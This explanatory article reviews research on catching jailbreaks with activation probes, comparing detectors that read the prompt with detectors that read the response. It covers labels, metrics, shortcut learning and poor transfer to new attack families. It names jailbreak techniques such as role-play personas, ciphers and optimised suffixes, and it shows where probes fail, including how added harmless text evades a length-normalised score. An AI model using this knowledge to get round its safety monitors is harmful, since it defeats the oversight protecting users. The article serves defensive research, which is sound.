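# Detecting jailbreaks from a language model's activations: reading the prompt or reading the response

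## What do the two kinds of detector read, and when?

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that aims to bypass a language model's safeguards and extract harmful information. Some jailbreaks put the request in a story, some encode it in a cipher, and some add a suffix of odd characters that an algorithm has optimised. Jailbreaks that share a method form an attack family. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the training fails often enough that many add a detector, a separate check that flags attacks so the system can block them.

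Many detectors are themselves language models. The guard models in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for instance, read the text of a conversation and classify it as safe, unsafe or controversial. Another kind of detector needs less computation. It is a small classifier that looks for signs of harm in the guarded model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues, who describe such detectors at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), point out that the model has to compute these activations anyway, so only the classifier adds computation. The classifier can read the activations for the prompt, before the model answers, or those for the response, as the model generates it.

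### One pass for the prompt, then one for each token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. A request goes through two phases, which *FlowPrefill* (2026), a paper on serving systems, calls prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and predicts the first token of the response. During decode, it appends that token to the sequence, predicts the next one, and repeats until the response ends. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) explains that the whole prompt takes one pass through the full stack, however long it is, and each later pass adds one token. The model caches intermediate results for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to process the prompt again on each pass, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025)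 explains.

At each layer, the model computes one vector for each token. This vector is the token's activation, or hidden state, and in a model of 7 to 8 billion parameters it usually holds a few thousand numbers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

activation at layer l = activation at layer l − 1 + attention term + feed-forward term

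The attention term brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it, but not from later tokens. An activation near the end of the prompt can therefore contain information about the whole request, and an activation in the response can contain information about both the request and everything the model has written so far.

A prompt-stage detector usually reads the activations at the final prompt token. This token comes after the entire request, and the model predicts the first word of its answer from there. In a chat model, it is normally the last of the fixed markers that the software adds after the user's text to signal the model's turn.

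### The same formula, once or many times

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise a property, such as harmfulness, from activations. The linear version takes two lines:

score = w·h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The second line is the sigmoid function, which maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high on harmful examples and low on benign ones. If h had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.2, the score would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.9, and p would be about 0.71. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would fire.

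The probe in *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) follows this method, including the threshold. To choose the layer, its designers trained a probe on every layer, scored each one on held-out parts of the training data and kept the most accurate.

A prompt-stage detector applies the formula once, before the user receives any of the response. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, and Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, both take h from the final prompt token. Doda's probes first compress the activation to 64 numbers. Other designs pool the prompt's tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, test several variants, including a probe on the average activation over the prompt.

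A generation-stage detector applies the formula again at every new token, producing a series of scores. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) works this way. A single odd token could push one score over the threshold, so the scores are averaged over a sliding window during training. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no trained weights. It measures whether each response token's activation is closer to a region typical of benign instructions or to one typical of malicious instructions, smooths the result, and raises an alert only when it stays above the threshold for three steps in a row.

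### Harmful request, successful attack, harmful response

What a probe detects depends on the labels in its training data, and papers on jailbreak detection label the same conversation in different ways. A request-harm label describes only the prompt. An attack-success label records whether a particular model complies with the prompt, so it describes both the prompt and that model. A response-harm label describes the text the model produced.

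When a user plainly asks for instructions to build a weapon and the model refuses, the request is harmful, but the attack has failed and the response is harmless. A prompt-stage probe that flags this conversation is correct under the request-harm label but raises a false alarm under the other two labels. The table compares this case with a jailbreak built on the same request.

| Conversation | Request harmful? | Attack succeeds? | Response harmful? |
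|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, model refuses | Yes | No | No |
| Jailbreak, model complies in full | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same jailbreak, stopped after a polite opening sentence | Yes | It would have | Not yet |

In practice, labels for request harm and attack success often differ. Kirch and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and trained their probes on attack success. Against Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's open models, the best method worked 40% of the time and the median method 4%. Since every request was harmful, the two labels differ on at least 60% of attempts. Success also varies between models. Liu and colleagues found that a role-play template known as AIM succeeded in 1% of attempts on Llama-2-7B and 98% on Vicuna-7B, with no defence running on either.

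Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, built this distinction into their detector, SafeSwitch. A harmful response requires both a harmful instruction and a model that complies, so they trained a probe for each condition and multiplied the two probabilities. When they moved both probes from the last prompt token to a few tokens into the response, the compliance probe improved, but the probe for harmful instructions got much worse. They attributed the decline to noise, because the prompt alone determines whether an instruction is harmful and the response tokens add no information about it. Whether waiting helps therefore depends on the label, and a comparison of the two stages that also changes the label can't isolate the effect of waiting.

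Zhao and colleagues found a related split within the prompt. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered mainly by whether the instruction was harmful, while activations at the last of the markers that follow the instruction clustered mainly by whether the model went on to refuse.

Some papers use another target. The detector in *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) separates jailbreak attempts from benign instructions, so it is unclear which class a harmful request made without a jailbreak belongs to. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* are trained on one label per exchange but must score every token. If an exchange turns harmful only in its fourth paragraph, the training method has to let the probe score the first three as harmless.

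The labels themselves are also open to dispute. For *WildGuard* (2024), Rao, Han and colleagues had three people judge each test item separately for prompt harm, response harm and refusal. Agreement was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.50 for response harm and 0.72 for refusal, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The harm labels are therefore less certain than the refusal labels, and a harm detector inherits that uncertainty.

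### What the figures measure

Suppose that a test holds 200 jailbreak attempts and 1,000 benign conversations, and that a detector produces these invented counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Benign conversations | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 150 of 200, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of benign conversations that it flags, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 94%, but a detector that never flags anything would reach 83% on the same test. For this reason, *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* reports detection and false positive rates beside accuracy.

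A false positive rate of 2% is also high when attacks are rare. If a service handles a million conversations and 100 of them are attacks, this detector catches 75 attacks and interrupts about 20,000 harmless conversations. The false positive rate also depends heavily on the benign test data. Doda's probes flagged between 23% and 36% of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Anthropic's full system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of production traffic. We can't tell from these two figures which detector is better, because ordinary traffic contains far fewer prompts that sound dangerous.

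Both rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the detector catch more attacks but also flag more innocent users. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign conversation, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But most of the curve lies at false positive rates that no service would accept. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a version restricted to false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives the low end more weight.

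Attack success rate is the share of attempts that end in a harmful response, so it measures the model and detector together. Suppose the model alone would have complied with 80 of the 200 attempts, a rate of 40%. If the detector's 150 flags include 70 of those 80, and the system blocks them before any harmful text gets out, 10 attacks succeed and the rate drops to 5%. The detector still missed 50 attempts, but the model refused 40 of them. A low attack success rate can therefore result as much from the model's own refusals as from a good detector, and it is hard to interpret without the undefended model's rate.

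### New examples and new families

Researchers often test a probe on a randomly chosen fifth of their data. If the data contain 300 requests in the same role-play template, about 240 go into training and the other 60 into the test, so a probe that has merely learned to recognise the template will do well. A harder test uses an unseen attack family, which in this example means leaving all role play out of the data used to train the probe or set its threshold. Because attackers keep inventing methods, this test is a better guide to how a detector will perform after release.

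Kirch and colleagues first trained probes on data that included every attack method. These probes predicted attack success with over 80% accuracy on three of five models and at least 70% on the other two. They then held out the ten most successful methods one at a time. Mean accuracy on the held-out method was typically under 70%, and individual results were often below chance. Even these results may overstate how well the probes generalize to new kinds of attack, because holding out one role-play template leaves similar ones in the training data.

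Other papers separate training and test data differently. Kramár and colleagues keep their sets of existing jailbreaks out of both the training data and the validation data used to set the threshold. Doda trains only on plain harmful and benign prompts, so every jailbreak wrapper is new to the probe. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* tests its probes on a mix of transformations that were in their training data and others that were not, so the overall score does not separately measure transfer to new families.

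### One role-play jailbreak, two detectors

A user might ask the model to play a character with no rules, set a scene over several paragraphs, and have another character ask how to make something dangerous. The model processes the whole prompt in one pass. A prompt-stage probe at the final prompt token returns, say, p = 0.3. That is below the threshold, so the model starts generating a response and the probe is not used again.

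Such misses are common. When Doda wrapped plain harmful requests in jailbreak templates, including role play, the probes' detection rate fell from 95% to 72% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 95% to 64% on OLMo3-7B, another open model.

A generation-stage detector takes over from the prompt-stage probe once the model begins its response. The response opens with scene-setting, and the scores stay low. The scores climb when the character begins to list materials and steps, and after several high readings the system cuts the response short. By then the user may have some of the answer on screen. If the model had refused, the scores could have stayed low throughout, and there would have been no harmful answer to cut short.

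Liu and colleagues report this pattern in real activations. At the end of the prompt, jailbreaks were often among the benign examples, and they moved towards the harmful region as the model wrote its response. But their curves are averages over attacks, so they don't show that a detector would catch an attack family it was not trained on, or catch it early enough to matter. Does waiting for response tokens improve transfer to unseen attack families, and what are the drawbacks?

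## Why do prompt-stage detectors miss jailbreaks they were not trained on?

Prompt-stage detectors do well on the attack families in their training data but often badly on others, which is one reason to wait for the response. In an early example, the probes that Kirch and colleagues tested in 2024 did worse than chance on some attack methods held out of training. Half of the attacks in the balanced data succeeded, so guessing would be right about half the time. A lower score suggests that the pattern a probe learned from nine attack methods was associated with the opposite outcome on the tenth.

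More flexible classifiers didn't solve the problem. The team tried linear probes, a small neural network and a small transformer, and none transferred consistently to jailbreak methods held out of training. The exception was Ministral-8B, a model without safety fine-tuning. On that model, all three kinds of probe averaged above 70% on held-out methods. Attacks may have less to overcome in such a model, so the prompts that succeed may have more in common.

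These probes predicted whether an attack would succeed, rather than whether a request was harmful. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different attack methods succeed through different features of the prompt. When they used the probes to shift the model's activations during generation, the model's rate of compliance changed, so the probes had captured features that affect its behaviour. But a feature can affect whether one kind of attack succeeds without helping to predict whether another will. These results tell us little about probes trained to detect harmful requests, which also failed on unfamiliar data in later studies, apparently for a different reason.

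### How a shortcut produces a near-perfect score

A probe learns whatever best separates the two classes in its training data. If the harmful prompts all share an incidental trait, such as a template or a way of phrasing questions, that trait can separate the classes as well as harmfulness does. Researchers call reliance on such a trait shortcut learning.

Imagine an activation with only two numbers. One measures how much the prompt looks like a role-play script, and the other measures how harmful the request is. The training data consist of role-play jailbreaks and ordinary questions. The role-play number is always 1 for the jailbreaks and 0 for the questions, while the harm number varies from prompt to prompt. Because role play is the cleaner signal, training could put most of the weight on it:

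score = 6 × role play + 1 × harm − 3

The table applies this probe, with the usual threshold of p = 0.5, to four invented prompts.

| Prompt | Role play | Harm | Score | p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreak, like those in training | 1 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.98 | Flagged, correctly |
| Ordinary question, like those in training | 0 | 0.1 | −2.9 | 0.05 | Passed, correctly |
| Jailbreak in a cipher | 0 | 0.8 | −2.2 | 0.10 | Missed |
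| Harmless fantasy role play | 1 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.96 | False alarm |

A random test split contains only prompts like those in the top two rows, so the probe scores 100%. But it misses the cipher prompt and wrongly flags the fantasy game. The cipher prompt's harm number is as high as the role-play jailbreak's, so the probe could have caught it, but it gave that number too little weight. A probe with weights of 0 and 6 would get all four prompts right, but it would score no higher on the random split, so that test gives a researcher no reason to prefer it.

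### Plain harmful requests from a new source

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether real probes rely on shortcuts like this. They took activations from the last layer at the final prompt token of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, another simple classifier, trained on one collection of harmful questions and on harmless instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. They tested each probe on held-out prompts from the same sources, then on collections it had never seen. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for three of the models.

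| Model | Harmful training data | Same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
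| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests here, so the last two columns are detection rates. These rates ranged from 0% to 43% across the seven models and were no higher for larger models. The probes failed even though these were plain requests, with no role play or cipher to disguise them.

Part of the drop comes from the study's design. Each probe was trained on at most 500 harmful prompts from a single collection, and its threshold was set on the same training data. On new collections, the probes classified most prompts as benign, whether harmful or not. A lower threshold might therefore have caught some of the harmful prompts they missed, but with more false alarms.

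The controlled tests provide stronger evidence of shortcuts. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier on counts of words and short word sequences, without using the model's activations. On test prompts from the same sources as its training data, it scored between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. Since these counts are enough to do well on the benchmarks, a probe's high score on the same test is poor evidence that it detects harm, though this doesn't prove that the probes count words.

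The team then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should pass these cleaned requests as benign. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe passed only 21% of the cleaned AdvBench requests. Across three models and four harmful datasets, the share passed ranged from 8% to 37%. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned requests, the Llama probe passed 96% of the AdvBench set. The rephrasing was meant to change only the wording and keep the harmless meaning, so many of the probe's verdicts evidently depended on instruction patterns.

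One weakness of this experiment is that some cleaned requests may have read strangely, because GPT-4o was told to use words that sound or look like the originals, such as "book" for "bomb". The experiment also lacks the reverse case, in which a request stays harmful but loses its usual phrasing. That would test directly whether new phrasing makes the probe miss harm.

The probes also reacted to particular words. On the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process, they raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time. Probing a different layer helped little. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the first layer scored 98% on familiar data and 23% on AdvBench, while one on the last layer scored 99.5% and 42%. Other classifiers, and models without instruction tuning, gave similar results.

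Yet the models can recognise these requests as harmful. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them to classify each prompt, all three identified at least 96% of the AdvBench and HarmBench requests as harmful. This rules out the simplest explanation for the probes' failure, which is that the models can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But because the models were explicitly asked to classify the prompts, the result doesn't establish that the same information is present at the final token of an ordinary prompt.

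*The Illusion of Intent* addresses the same question by removing the words that best predict the label. Across several models, this lowered the AUROC of linear probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no useful information would score about 0.5. Below 0.10, the probe rates the harmless prompt as the more malicious one in over nine out of ten pairs. The signal left in the activations therefore predicted the opposite label.

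This result is hard to interpret alone because removing words can also remove the harm. A fairer test keeps the vocabulary and changes the intent, as in "How do I lock my brother out of his account?" and "My brother is locked out of his account. How do I help?" (an invented pair). *The Illusion of Intent* uses such pairs and finds further weaknesses in standard probes. Training probes on such pairs substantially improved their performance on this kind of pair, though only in a pilot study.

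### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A natural remedy is to train on more varied data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 datasets, totaling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden information, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model processes, such as an email. The detector is the linear probe from the previous section, a logistic regression. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reads the last layer's activations at the end of the user's message, a few tokens before the model begins its answer.

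Fomin compared two ways of testing a probe. Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts, and each part serves once as the test set for a probe trained on the other four. Every dataset therefore appears in both the training and test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the probe on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged two very similar datasets beforehand, which left 17 rounds.

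| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The AUROC of 0.912 averages over very uneven results. When each dataset was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 91% of AdvBench, 56% of a set of multilingual jailbreaks and 43% of HarmBench. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of Dolly and 17% of a collection of ordinary company emails. Results also varied by model. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 99% and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none. None of this could have been predicted from the random-split scores alone.

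More varied training data does seem to help. Wang and colleagues' probes, trained on a single source of harmful prompts, caught at most 42% of AdvBench on the same Llama model. But Fomin's result is better partly because the training data included a similar dataset. AdvBench and HarmBench prompts have similar activations, and when Fomin left both out of training at once, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%.

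Leaving out both datasets in the jailbreak category lowered the score by only one point more than leaving out one at a time. Two datasets outside that category also contain jailbreaks, so the small difference may not reflect good transfer to unseen attack families. A left-out dataset differs from the training data in format, topics and writing style as well as attack methods, so it's unclear which difference caused a low score.

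The probe may be relying on a shortcut, recognising which dataset a prompt came from rather than whether it is malicious. Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign, so identifying the source is enough to label any prompt from those 11. The source is also easy to identify, since a separate classifier given the same activations as the probe named the correct dataset for 89% of prompts.

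To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero and ideally each with one meaning. Each feature has a weight in the full classifier, and Fomin checked how much of the weight survived when each dataset was left out:

retention = lowest value of (weight with one dataset left out / weight with all datasets)

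A feature that keeps its weight throughout has a retention near 1. One that depends on a single dataset has a retention near 0, or below 0 if its weight changes sign. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B had a retention below 0.5. This cut-off is arbitrary, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share of Llama features counted as shortcuts from 14% to 56%.

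The evidence that these shortcuts explain the gap is weaker. When Fomin removed the 14 features on Llama, AUROC changed by only 0.1 percentage points because other features made up for the loss, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation either. On five datasets that contain both classes in substantial numbers, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out of training than in cross-validation.

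Standard remedies didn't close the gap either. Fomin tried seven, including giving small datasets more weight and training the classifier so that it couldn't identify the source dataset. The best raised accuracy by 0.7 points. The worst, which removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, although removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Removing the identifying directions improved detection by 21 points on one set of email injections but reduced it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to detect attacks, so a developer can't simply delete it.

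Some misses may depend on where the probe reads as well as on what it learned. Moving the probe to the final prompt token raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on the email injections from 71% to 29%.

Despite transferring poorly, an activation probe can catch more unfamiliar jailbreaks than a detector that reads text. At a stricter threshold, Fomin's probe caught 60% of jailbreaks from datasets left out of training and flagged 3.7% of benign prompts. Llama Guard, Meta's text-reading guard model, caught 29% of the same jailbreaks and flagged 3.0% of benign prompts. Llama Guard did better on plain harmful requests, catching 97% compared with the probe's 65%.

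### Does early separation show that a probe will generalise?

Some evidence seems to conflict with this. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found that jailbreak and benign prompts separate clearly in a model's early layers. Their eight models included versions of GPT-J, Llama and Mistral with and without instruction tuning, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. For each layer, they stacked the activations into a three-way array of prompts, token positions and activation values, compressed it to 20 numbers per prompt, and trained a small classifier on those numbers. The F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, were high for all eight models. They conclude that jailbreaks leave stable signatures inside the model that a detector can use.

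Kadali and Papalexakis's data can't show whether those signatures carry over to new attack families. They trained their classifiers on a public dataset of jailbreak and benign prompts, whose jailbreaks came from a collection called In the Wild Jailbreak Prompts. For a later test, they drew 200 prompts from the same collection. Both sets consist mainly of written instructions, such as role play and orders to ignore safety rules, and neither includes attacks optimised by an algorithm, such as the odd suffixes produced by a method called GCG.

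The 200 prompts were also used to test a defence that skips layers in which the classifier finds a strong jailbreak signal, so the results measure how well the defence worked, not how often the classifier detected jailbreaks. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed, the defence stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and 94 of 100 benign prompts still received a normal answer. A jailbreak counted as stopped if the model produced garbled or truncated text. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that the defence failed to stop were role-play or persona attacks, even though the training data contained such attacks.

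A classifier that separates jailbreaks from other prompts in the first few layers may also be relying on a shortcut, such as the wording of familiar jailbreak templates. Kadali and Papalexakis themselves describe early layers as capturing local patterns of syntax, with meaning emerging deeper in the model. Wang and colleagues' first-layer probe on Llama-3.1-8B did very well on familiar data but missed three quarters of AdvBench. High scores in early layers therefore don't show whether a classifier will transfer to new attacks, which can only be determined by testing it on attacks from sources outside its training data.

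### Could probes on response tokens fail in the same way?

All five studies test probes on prompts, and none shows that probes on response tokens avoid this fault. There is reason to expect it there too, because some jailbreaks specify the form of the answer as well as its content. One attack in Kirch and colleagues' data includes an instruction to put "Developer Mode Output" before unsafe answers, and several prompts that got past Kadali and Papalexakis's defence require a speaker tag such as "AIM:". A response probe trained on these attacks could learn to detect these labels and miss harmful answers that lack them.

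If most of the harmless responses in the training data are refusals, a probe can also score well by separating refusal from compliance, and it may then flag ordinary helpful answers. Even when a response has no tag or stock phrase, its activations can contain traces of the jailbreak template in the prompt, and the probe can learn those.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence from probes that score an exchange as the model generates its answer. On conversations about chemical and biological weapons, existing designs often rely on a few high-scoring tokens, so a technical term in a legitimate scientific discussion can set off a false alarm. The problem persisted even though earlier training data already included many harmless conversations from the same fields. The paper attributes it partly to the training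 method, which lets the highest-scoring passages dominate the score for the whole exchange.

An alternative method averages the eight highest-scoring windows of text and penalises uneven scores in harmless exchanges. At a false positive rate of 1%, it raised the detection rate by about 36% relative to earlier streaming probes. This suggests that much of the problem came from how the earlier probes learned from the exchange, and that better training can reduce it.

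He and colleagues also tested these probes on models fine-tuned to converse in ciphers, and AUROC reached about 0.99, so the probes weren't simply matching spelled-out words. A probe can still rely too heavily on one concept, such as the name of a pathogen, once the model has decoded it. The probes read the user's tokens as well as the model's, so the study can't show how much of the keyword problem comes from the response.

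A successful jailbreak has to produce harmful content, whatever form the prompt takes. This gives a response probe a signal shared across attack families, but the probe may still learn an easier cue from its training data. One test would be to have the model give harmless answers in a familiar jailbreak persona. A probe that fires on those answers has learned the persona. The reverse test would give the probe harmful answers from an attack family missing from its training data, with none of the familiar tags or phrases.

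## Is the harmful request absent from the prompt's activations, or read at the wrong token?

Shortcut learning explains some of the jailbreaks that prompt-stage probes miss, and the choice of token may explain others. Many of these probes read only the final prompt token, but a jailbreak template can surround a one-line request with paragraphs of other text. Signs of harm may be strong in the activations while the model processes the request and have faded by the end of the prompt. If so, a detector that read more of the prompt could catch the attack before the model wrote anything, and there would be less reason to wait for the response.

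### The same requests, plain and wrapped

Doda tested this idea with probes that copy the design of SafeSwitch. Han and colleagues describe that system as follows. When the probe fires, it switches on a modified output layer that steers the model towards a refusal. Otherwise, the model answers as usual. Doda used the released SafeSwitch probe for Llama-3.1-8B and trained similar ones for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B.

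Doda tested each probe on held-out unsafe requests from SorryBench, first as written and then inside jailbreak templates from HarmBench, which made 900 wrapped prompts in all. Detection fell from 94.6% to 86.9% on Mistral, in addition to the drops on Llama and OLMo3 described earlier. The underlying requests were the same, so the wrappers must have caused these drops.

Unfamiliar datasets alone caused these probes to miss few harmful requests. They caught over 99% of AdvBench and at least 96% of HarmBench's plain requests, most of which Wang and colleagues' probes had missed. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the wrapped requests, but it would also add to the already frequent false alarms on XSTest.

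A larger probe didn't reliably help either. Compressing the activations to 1,024 numbers instead of 64 raised detection from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama and from 86.9% to 87.6% on Mistral, but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3.

Doda then measured what the compression discards. Let d be the average difference, at the final token, between the missed jailbreaks and the benign training prompts. The share of d that the probe can use is

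visible share = (length of the part of d that survives compression)² / (length of d)²

This share was only 2.4% to 3.5%, compared with 9.0% to 12.6% for the difference between plain harmful and benign training prompts. The missed jailbreaks did differ from benign prompts at the final token, but mostly in ways that don't affect the probe's score. Much of that difference could be the style of the wrapper, which shouldn't affect a harm detector, so the measurement doesn't establish that the final token still contains usable information about harm.

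### High scores on the request's own tokens

Doda also ran the same probes at every token of the prompt. Token matching located the original request inside the wrapped prompt for 87 of the 250 misses on Llama, 65 of 118 on Mistral and 127 of 328 on OLMo3. In all 279 cases, the probe flagged the prompt at some token within the request but no longer flagged it at the final token. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, while the final score averaged 0.174. When Doda presented SorryBench requests without a wrapper, the final score on Llama stayed at 0.929.

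A high score at one token is poor evidence of harm, so it doesn't show that the probe detected the request and the wrapper then hid it. When Doda flagged any prompt with a high score at any token, the rule caught 100% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 100% of XSTest. The highest score in a harmless XSTest prompt averaged 0.998 on Llama, the same as in the harmful requests. The probes were trained only on final tokens, and their scores at other positions may mean something different.

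A useful control would put harmless requests into the same templates and check whether the probe fires on those too. The experiment provides no evidence about position for the 417 misses in which token matching didn't locate the request.

### Scoring the whole prompt as a sequence

Doda's trajectory model gives better evidence because it distinguishes jailbreaks from XSTest prompts instead of flagging both. It compares the sequence of activations over the user's text with sequences from plain harmful and benign prompts, in four steps.

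1. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the 64 directions in which the training activations vary most, and reduces each token's activation to 64 numbers. PCA ignores the labels, unlike the probe's compression, which training shapes to separate the two classes.
2. Doda fits two hidden Markov models, one to the harmful training prompts and one to the benign ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as the output of a process that switches between unseen states. Each model here has two states. Each state has a typical value and spread for each of the 64 numbers, and the model also learns how likely the process is to stay in a state or switch.
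3. For a new prompt of T tokens, the score is s = (1/T) × [log p(sequence under the harmful model) − log p(sequence under the benign model)].
4. The detector fires if s exceeds a threshold, which Doda set to give the best accuracy on the plain training prompts. Neither jailbreaks nor XSTest prompts influenced it.

Suppose 40 of a prompt's 200 tokens contain the harmful request. The harmful model fits each of those 40 tokens better by 3 units of log-probability, and the benign model fits each of the other 160 better by 0.5. The total is 120 − 80 = 40, and dividing by 200 tokens gives s = 0.2. With a threshold of 0, the detector flags the prompt even though it ends with harmless-looking text.

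Dividing by T keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long, but it also lets attackers lower the score by adding harmless text. If they add another 200 tokens of the same text, the total becomes 120 − 180 = −60, s falls to −0.15, and the detector misses the attack.

The table compares the trajectory model with the final-token probe. All figures are percentages of prompts flagged.

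| Model | Jailbreaks, final token | Jailbreaks, trajectory | XSTest, final token | XSTest, trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 98.1 | 23.0 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9 | 97.0 | 32.5 | 15.0 |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6 | 97.0 | 36.0 | 6.0 |

Detection rose and false alarms fell, and changing the threshold could not have done both. The trajectory model caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the final-token probe missed.

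It is unclear how much of this gain comes from reading more tokens, because Doda changed the tokens, the compression and the type of classifier together. The benign test is also narrow. XSTest consists of plain questions, while the jailbreaks use elaborate templates, so the model could be reacting to the templates. Within each set, Doda found rank correlations of −0.03 to 0.48 between prompt length and score. These weak to moderate correlations make it unlikely that the score measures only length, but length or style could still explain part of the gap between the sets.

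All the templates came from one source, and no attacker tried to evade the model. Doda presents it as a diagnostic for the final-token probe's failures and doesn't propose deploying it.

*What Intermediate Layers Know* also finds a signal in how activations change over the prompt. Its method turns a middle layer's activation at each token into a prediction of the next token and measures how uncertain that prediction is. Whether uncertainty rose or fell over the prompt separated harmful from benign prompts better than its average level did. But most of the harmful prompts were plain requests, and the separation weakened on harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence for reading the prompt as a sequence than for any claim about unseen jailbreaks.

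### Combining token scores without losing the request

A detector can use every token without a hidden Markov model by scoring the tokens separately and pooling the scores into one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) defines several pooling rules, including the mean, the maximum and the highest mean over a sliding window.

Suppose a probe gives a score of 4 to every token of a harmful request and −1 to nearly every other token, and fires when the score is above 0. One 1,000-token prompt contains a 30-token harmful request. Another is harmless but contains one odd token that also scores 4.

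| Pooling rule | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.85, missed | −0.995, passed |
| Highest single token | 4, flagged | 4, false alarm |
| Highest mean over 10 neighbouring tokens | 4, flagged | −0.5, passed |

Kramár and colleagues found the same trade-off when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes read the whole prompt but not the response. For one of the tests, the team applied known jailbreak methods, including optimised suffixes, to harmful requests. The table shows error rates in percent for four of the probes.

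| Probe and pooling rule | Jailbreaks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 70.5 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear, highest running average | 3.0 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 2.4 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention, highest sliding window | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 11.5 |

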